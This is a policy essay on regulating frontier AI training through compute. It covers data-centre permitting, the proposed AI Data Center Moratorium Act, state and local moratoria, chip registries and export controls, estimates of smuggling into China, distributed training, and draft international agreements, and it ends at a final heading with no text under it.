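A government that can't easily detect training runs could restrict the buildings where they happen. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and they need a site with a large supply of electricity and cooling. Local and state officials already decide who may build such sites. Some American politicians want to slow AI by refusing that permission, which wouldn't require a new licensing office or knowledge of what any developer is training.

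### The permissions a large site needs

In the United States, a large data centre needs permission from several bodies, mostly local or state ones, and the requirements vary from place to place.

| Permission | Who usually decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Location, noise, distance from homes |
| Building | City or county | Safety of the structure and wiring |
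| Air quality | State or local environmental agency | Pollution from diesel generators and gas turbines |
| Water | State agency or local utility | Supply and waste water |
| Grid connection | Utility and regional grid operator | Whether the system can carry the load, and who pays for upgrades |

Many counties used to allow data centres "by right", so anyone who followed the zoning rules could build one. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists several, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia, that now require a special permit, with site assessments, noise studies and public hearings. Pennsylvania has made local consent a condition of state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

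These grounds seldom cover what the chips compute. Cooling fans, for example, make the same noise whether the servers are training a model or streaming films. An agency can normally refuse a permit only for reasons that its governing law allows, so an air regulator that refused to permit a gas turbine because it was worried about superintelligence would probably lose in court.

Even a rule that considers how a site is used may favour a use that a training licence would need to cover. New York's pause on large data centres exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the exemption covers Empire AI, a research consortium. The exemption suits a policy about electricity bills, but a training licence could hardly exempt research.

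Developers can also avoid one of the five permissions, the grid connection, by generating their own power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, at least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will run on their own gas plants. This spares them the long wait for a connection, but they need an air permit for the plant instead.

### How visible the biggest sites are

The largest AI data centres are enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026, counting only the power available to the computing equipment:

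| Site | Power now | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest planned |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest data centre planned, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

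Nobody can hide a building site of that size, and Epoch AI finds most of what it knows in public material. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite photograph: rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. In one case its researchers knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the images for cleared land, then recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

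Researchers can estimate a data centre's power by counting its cooling fans, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Air permits also give the number and size of the backup generators, and grid operators sometimes announce large new loads. Epoch's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, but they can be far off when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Fairwater in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

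Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and says that sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. An H100 with its share of the server, network and other equipment uses about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), so a site with 100 MW for computing could hold about 71,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. A developer could therefore do a run at the usual American threshold at a site that the best public tracking might overlook.

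Even detailed documentation of a data centre shows little about how it is used. Epoch warns that one data centre can run many jobs at once for different customers, and that the contracts are often secret. A government with powers to demand utility bills and customer lists would learn much more than Epoch can, but those records would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving one.

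### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The most ambitious attempt to control AI training by restricting data-centre construction is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version. Neither bill has become law.

The bill would stop anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center". A site under common ownership or control counts as one if it meets either of two tests:

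- **Use.** It serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- **Power and equipment.** It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and required the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. Under these laws, new data centres could not raise household electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

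None of these conditions requires a licence to train. The first requires approval only for release, so the moratorium could end with training still unregulated. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, so they work better as a statement of what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made this bargain explicit in July when he said that AI needed guardrails or construction should halt (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

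The bill's enforcement provisions are limited. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering eleven subjects that include water, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not what the site computes.

### What fits under 20 megawatts

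Twenty megawatts is about a fiftieth of the power at New Carlisle, which makes the limit sound strict. At 1.4 kW each, however, 20 MW can run

20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 H100s.

Together they perform about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in 20 days and 10²⁶ in about 202 days.

This slightly overstates what the limit allows, because the 1.4 kW leaves out cooling and other overheads, while the bill's limit seems to apply to the whole site. Epoch assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 to 1.4 times the power used for computing. However, newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing, so the limit allows more of it. OpenAI's Abilene site should hold the equivalent of a million H100s when it reaches 1.2 GW, or 1.2 kW for each one, including overheads.

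| What shares the 20 MW | H100-equivalents | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s and other computing equipment only | 14,300 | 20 | 202 |
| H100s, with overheads of 20 per cent | 11,900 | 24 | 243 |
| H100s, with overheads of 40 per cent | 10,200 | 28 | 284 |
| Newer chips at Abilene's planned efficiency, overheads included | 16,700 | 17 | 174 |

Sites of this size exist. According to Epoch data republished by Globaia, a cluster that xAI installed in part of an Atlanta building has 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s on 17.3 MW. With overheads, it would draw roughly 21 to 24 MW, just over the power cutoff. A slightly smaller cluster would stay under the cutoff and could still complete a training run at the American threshold in less than a year.

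The power test has a second gap. It applies only to sites that exceed 20 MW and have either dense racks or liquid cooling. H100s come in air-cooled servers of eight, which need about 11 kW at 1.4 kW a chip. A developer that put one server in each rack, and wired the racks for no more than that, could build a site of any size without meeting the test. The site would need more floor space and longer cables, and it couldn't use the newest equipment, which draws far more power per rack. The test would also apply to a liquid-cooled supercomputer that a national laboratory uses for physics, since the bill has no exemption for research.

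The "at scale" test would have to close both gaps, but the bill doesn't set a threshold for it. One official might set it at a thousand chips and another at fifty thousand. Senator Mark Warner's separate data-centre bill has a similar problem, because it defines an AI data centre partly by whether at least 20 per cent of the facility is used for AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate that percentage. It could be measured by floor space, electricity, chips or hours.

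Any use test would require officials to find out what the chips are doing. They would have to inspect records of the computing jobs repeatedly, because an operator can change a building's use in an afternoon without altering the building. The permit office would then be doing most of what a licensing body does. A law that already requires a licence above 10²⁶ FLOP would give inspectors a clearer question to answer.

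### What states and localities have stopped

Local governments have stopped more data centres than Congress has. By August 2026 they had enacted over 530 laws banning or restricting data centres, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most local moratoria are pauses while officials write standards, though the resulting patchwork of rules adds time and expense. They range from six months in Harpersville, Alabama, to more than five years in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited the water supply. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that neither place had received a specific proposal.

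Several groups count the affected projects. Heatmap Pro counts cancellations after local opposition. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, and those for early 2026 in Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch uses a wider category that includes delays. Its totals appear in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The latest figures are from Relae, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

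| Period | Counted by | Outcome | Projects | Size or planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 6 | |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | At least 25 | 4.7 GW |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | At least 20 | 3.5 GW, $41.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
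| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Opposition appears to have delayed far more projects than it ended, judging by the first quarter of 2026, the only quarter with counts of both. Of the 16 projects cancelled in the third quarter, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

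The largest data centre cancelled in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a 1 GW site near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Its developers had promised to supply their own water and hide the buildings from drivers. They lost a planning board vote in October 2025 and withdrew in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks.

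The totals in the table don't show how many cancelled projects were later built somewhere else. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker rules, and some places clearly expect this. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a site across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. The totals also include projects that might have failed anyway. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 GW due that year to be delayed, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

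State-wide measures are harder to avoid, though few have taken effect. Maine's legislature passed the first state moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). Texas, where Abilene is, halted new grid connections for data centres until an audit is complete, though a site with its own gas plant could presumably still open.

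New York was the first to pause permits. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centres that could use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause doesn't affect local permits or state applications that were already complete. It could still have a large effect, since data centres requesting nearly 12 GW were waiting for grid connections in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

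The state's legislature had already passed a stricter bill that imposed a one-year moratorium on permits above 20 MW. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill was on its way to the governor on 2 December. The difference matters for training because a site just below the governor's higher limit, with overheads of 20 per cent, could hold about 29,800 H100s and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 97 days.

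So far these measures have had little visible effect on frontier training. The average project cancelled in early 2026 was about 175 MW, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks if filled with modern AI chips. But AI companies found other places to build. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, including throughout the surge in local refusals. None of the five largest planned sites is in New York.

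### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Authorities also have to enforce a permit refusal, and xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a discouraging precedent. In 2024 the company wanted more electricity than the local grid could supply in time, so it brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. It argued that the turbines were temporary, and the Shelby County Health Department, which issues the permits, considered turbines on site for less than a year exempt.

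The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, disputed that reading of the law. Aerial photographs it commissioned in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site, and thermal images showed at least 33 running. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15.

The county decided on the turbines' air permit too late to affect the training run that mattered most. The site, Colossus 1, grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch. That February, xAI released Grok-3, which it had trained there and which was the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Grok-3 had been on sale for five months when the county made its decision.

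Outsiders easily detected the equipment in Memphis, but local officials interpreted the rules leniently and could act only on pollution. If they had ordered every turbine off, xAI would have lost part of its power supply but could have kept training with the rest. Epoch now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so the company named on a permit may not be the one training a model there.

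### What a construction freeze would leave running

S. 4214 would leave existing sites open. If New Carlisle's 1,037 MW powered only H100s, the site would have about 740,000 of them, enough to reach the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days. In 90 days it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 23 times the threshold. A freeze would therefore not stop the companies that already own or rent the biggest sites from training models stronger than today's.

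Limiting data-centre permits would slow the growth of companies' largest training runs, which could be very useful to anyone who wants more time. But companies could delay the effect by shifting chips from serving customers to training. A company that now uses a fifth of its computing power for training could in principle increase that fivefold without building anything, though it would have no computing power left to sell. More efficient algorithms would also keep increasing what companies could achieve with the same amount of computing. The limits would most hurt firms without a large site of their own, including any newcomer with a better safety record.

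Construction could also move abroad. The sponsors anticipated this, and the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, says the aim is to promote global coordination on AI safety. Hardly any country would qualify at first, because Congress would not yet have passed the laws used as the standard. American companies would therefore find it difficult to build in the Gulf or Europe instead. The ban would not affect chips already installed abroad or those that China makes for itself, and it would work only if officials could tell where exported chips end up.

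### The economic objections

A halt to construction would be expensive. Epoch puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per GW of computing power, and New Carlisle and Colossus 2 alone have almost 1.5 GW still to build, at a cost of about $56 billion. A freeze would also make computing power scarcer for everyone, including hospitals and small companies that will never train a frontier model, and raise the value of sites that the largest AI companies already have. *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed to a pause.

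Supporters reply that the boom is already harming the public. At a press conference in November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centres were driving up costs, straining the grid and polluting air and water (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The local gains are also smaller than the headline sums. Of Epoch's $38 billion, $26 billion goes on servers and networks, which few host counties produce, and only $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. The bill's conditions on wages, subsidies and electricity bills respond to complaints about who benefits.

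Those replies are more convincing on electricity costs than on AI safety. The bill's findings quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a pause or slowdown, but both men said they would want other countries to join. A domestic freeze doesn't include other countries, and the export ban would only pressure their governments to join. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, call instead for holding the companies accountable.

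Permits could still help enforce a training licence with much less burden. A federal law could require every site above, say, 10 MW to register, name the companies that use its chips and admit inspectors, while leaving noise and water to zoning boards. A site with 10 MW of computing equipment holds about 7,100 H100s, which would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The register would therefore include any single site that could complete such a run within a year on H100s, but the 10 MW threshold would have to fall as chips became more efficient.

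## Tracking chips and rented computing, at home and abroad

A register of data centres helps only if officials know where the chips are, and a company can rent chips for a training run without building a data centre. A government could instead track the chips from the factory to their owner and then to the customer who uses them. Nuclear inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium in much the same way.

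### A countable product with few makers

Only a few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The most advanced factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML builds all of them. WireScreen, which sells data on corporate ownership, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90 per cent of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025. WireScreen also estimates Nvidia's share of discrete graphics processors, the family that includes the H100, at about 92 per cent.

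The supply chain for AI chips is narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Outsiders can also count chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. But the count has to be very accurate. A developer could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual American threshold, in 90 days with 32,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 1.6 per cent of what Broadcom shipped that quarter. A tracking system that lost 2 per cent of one supplier's output for three months could therefore miss enough chips for such a run.

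Tracking could start late and still be useful, because sales are growing so fast. By Epoch's estimate, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chips sold before a registry opened would make up

1 ÷ 2.5² = 16 per cent

of all the computing power ever sold two years later. They would still number in the millions, though, so officials would have to find the large groups among them.

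### What the law requires in December 2026

Congress is close to changing the rules on chips, having attached three bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the text, not yet law, that a senior House Republican released on 8 December.

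| Tool | What officials would learn or control | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who first bought the chips | Exporters must keep records of controlled sales; the defence bill would add duties to track chips |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip now | Only a proposal |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents the chips | No general duty; the defence bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips |
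| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Not compulsory; a 2025 bill would require it for exported chips |
| Export licences | Which foreign buyers may have the chips | In force for advanced chips going to China since October 2022; the defence bill would tighten them |

Nearly all of the law on tracking chips and rented computing concerns exports. An American company that buys 100,000 chips for use in Texas has no general duty to report the purchase to the federal government, so a training licence would need new domestic rules.

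### Sales records and a chip registry

A seller's records name the first buyer, but chips can change hands afterwards. The most discussed case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved in court that the other roughly 50,000 went to China.

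Members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed. According to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made. His memory is weak evidence of what Nvidia's files contain. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia hadn't known. The episode shows a weakness of sales records, which officials usually see only after they have become suspicious and asked for them.

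A registry would routinely give them the information. Belfield proposes giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identity number, recording each transfer, and using random audits to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. These audits need to be repeated. Epoch describes a $120 million order large enough that Nvidia staff carried out an inspection to check that the equipment was installed, yet it counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted.

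The same registry could enforce a training licence at home. Belfield suggests that governments allow only developers who accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. A chip maker would have to refuse a very large order from a company without a licence, much as a chemical wholesaler must refuse some customers. This would put the duty on a few big suppliers, as the most successful controls on drug ingredients have done. Officials would need the power to inspect companies that already own enough chips.

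### Customer checks by cloud companies

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. If the estimate is right, officials could not tell from a registry of owners who uses almost half of the world's AI chips.

Cloud companies can fill much of that gap cheaply. They already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so they can calculate the customer's maximum possible computation without looking at its code or data. Under a training licence, a provider could ask for the licence number before renting out 32,000 H100s for three months. A customer could divide its order between several providers, so each provider would have to report large rentals to one office, which would add them up by ultimate owner.

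The United States has no such system. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs, but left office without finishing the rule. Epoch notes that current export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, provided they aren't on a sanctions list and don't use the chips for a forbidden purpose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks the American government can't know how China uses computing power, even if it doesn't want to interfere.

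The defence bill's licence for remote access would go further than a check, because officials could refuse the rental. It would be the nearest thing in American law to a licence for using computing power, though it would apply only to some foreign users.

### Location verification

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

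300,000 km a second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is shorter. The method is too coarse to identify a building, but several servers together can usually tell one country from another. It depends on a secret key inside the chip that nobody can copy, and on the owner keeping the chip connected.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required a check of this kind on exported chips. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the defence bill's tracking provisions more loosely, as new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

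A domestic licence depends more on what a chip is doing than on where it is. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors check this by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but also means that an honest company running an ordinary job might have to explain itself.

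### Export licences and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Export licences are the only tool in the table that has had years of serious enforcement. The United States began to require them for advanced chips going to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. It sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s in China before the Commerce Department required a licence for them too, in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the H20. American officials still license the stronger H200 case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

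The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the three bills. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in April with co-sponsors from both parties, and by July he had secured its place in the Senate's defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. It sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores

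1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

As introduced, the bill would require an individual licence for any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is in China or another "country of concern". The Commerce Department would have to refuse a licence for any chip that scores 21,000 or more, which includes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips but not the H200. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, it would have to refuse at 4,800 or more, so Nvidia couldn't design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the higher limit.

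The bill would cancel existing licences. Officials would have to reject new applications within one business day until shortly after the government sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. After that, two congressional committees would see every proposed licence at least 30 days before it took effect. The version in the defence bill seems milder. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months.

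The April text covers sales to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but not sales to an independent cloud company in Malaysia that rents its chips to a Chinese developer for training. The defence bill's licence for remote access would address this gap.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also let American companies that want to install chips abroad avoid some licence requirements by becoming a "trusted United States person". They would have to protect their chips, control remote access, know their customers, keep most of their computing power in the United States and submit to an audit or attestation every year. Congress could apply the same requirements to anyone who operates a large cluster in the United States.

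### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China, and enough for about twenty simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Epoch estimated the number of chips diverted from the legal supply chain in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations, which covered allegedly diverted chips equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Most of these came from the Megaspeed case and an American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom the government accuses of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch then assumed that investigators detect roughly a quarter of such trade, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, and that some of the allegations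 are false or exaggerated, which gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales and gave 700,000.

The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch based it partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as hard to find. Two earlier estimates of smuggling are similar in size to Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

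Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may already be in the count.

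Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them. Smugglers also responded to the rules. In the three months after the United States restricted the H20, they moved more than $1 billion of chips, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch cites.

### Chips made in China

China's other way around the controls is to make its own chips, but its output is so far small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

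Chinese chips are also weaker. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but to use domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

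These comparisons with Nvidia can mislead anyone designing a threshold, because an industry that is tiny compared with Nvidia can still be large enough to train frontier models. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* averages several estimates of Huawei's 2026 production, which comes to the equivalent of 390,000 H200s on paper. Even if Huawei's chips delivered only half of that in practice, they could complete six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in 90 days.

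### Less computing power, slightly weaker models

Export controls have probably affected the amount of computing power in China much more than the quality of Chinese models. By Epoch's count, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls can't explain the whole gap, since American companies have also had far more money to spend.

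Yet Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4 and the Kimi K3 models under the controls, and the best of these trail American models by months. The formula used earlier to relate a shortage of compute to a lag suggests why. If one country has 7.2 times as much computing power as another and equally good methods, the second is

ln 7.2 ÷ ln(5g)

years behind, or about nine months at g = 3 and six months at g = 10. If the smuggled chips had never arrived, China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025, and the same formula adds only one to two months to the lag. National totals are a crude stand-in for what one developer can use, and smugglers prefer the newest chips, which are the best for training. The true effect could be a few months larger.

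A company with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, serves fewer customers and can use fewer copies of a model at once, whether for research or for hacking. Controls on chips may therefore limit how much a country can do with a good model, even when they hardly delay its development.

A domestic registry should leak much less than the export controls have, because American officials could inspect buildings and question staff at home. They have little power to do either in China, and Beijing doesn't help them. But on these numbers, a licence meant to prevent every unapproved training run abroad would fail, because 5 per cent of Epoch's middle estimate is enough for one such run.

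### Training spread over several sites

Developers normally keep all the chips for a training run close together because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. Newer methods need much less traffic, so a developer can divide a run among several sites. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since few places can supply gigawatts of electricity to one site.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises two Epoch AI reviews of distributed training. One concluded that linking frontier-scale data centres was technically feasible, using the example of 23 large sites drawing 10 GW in total and joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The other collected the models that developers had already trained this way and forecast how large such runs could become. A network like the 23-site example would escape a rule that counts the chips in each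 building separately, but it would be impossible to hide.

Small sites are harder to regulate. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the cost penalty for dividing a training run among them rises steeply with the run's size, so low compute thresholds are much easier to evade than high ones. This is a problem for any government that plans to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improve, and it strengthens the case for starting at 10²⁶.

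Rahman proposes several remedies, including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Whistleblowing may be the most valuable, because a frontier run needs skilled staff who will usually understand what they are working on. A licensing law could protect employees who report an unlicensed run and pay them a share of the fine. It should also count all the operations in a run, wherever they take place, so that splitting the run never changes whether it needs a licence.

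### Rules for developers abroad

A national licence doesn't bind a company that trains in another country. An agreement between governments could, and proposals for one differ greatly in how much they would forbid.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted one of the strictest in 2025, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Rahman gives its compute terms:

| Activity | Rule under the draft agreement |
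|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |

The draft would also ban some AI research. Its limit on training is a hundredth of the usual American threshold. K2-Horizon's largest model and DeepSeek-V3 would both have been illegal, although neither was at the frontier. The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would need

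10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned amount. A single unregistered cluster is therefore harmless under the agreement's own standard. Rahman accepts the aim but thinks the registration rule needs strengthening against runs that combine many clusters.

Belfield would allow frontier training under supervision. National governments would start by requiring a risk assessment before each very large run, and might later require approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's oversight system. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

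Belfield proposes a training licence backed by an international body, which has a practical advantage over the MIRI draft. He expects it to cover five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, so a small inspectorate could manage. But he acknowledges that the proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made huge clusters unnecessary. Since 2024 the evidence has moved in that direction, though the best models still come from companies with enormous clusters.

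### Intrusiveness and China's incentives

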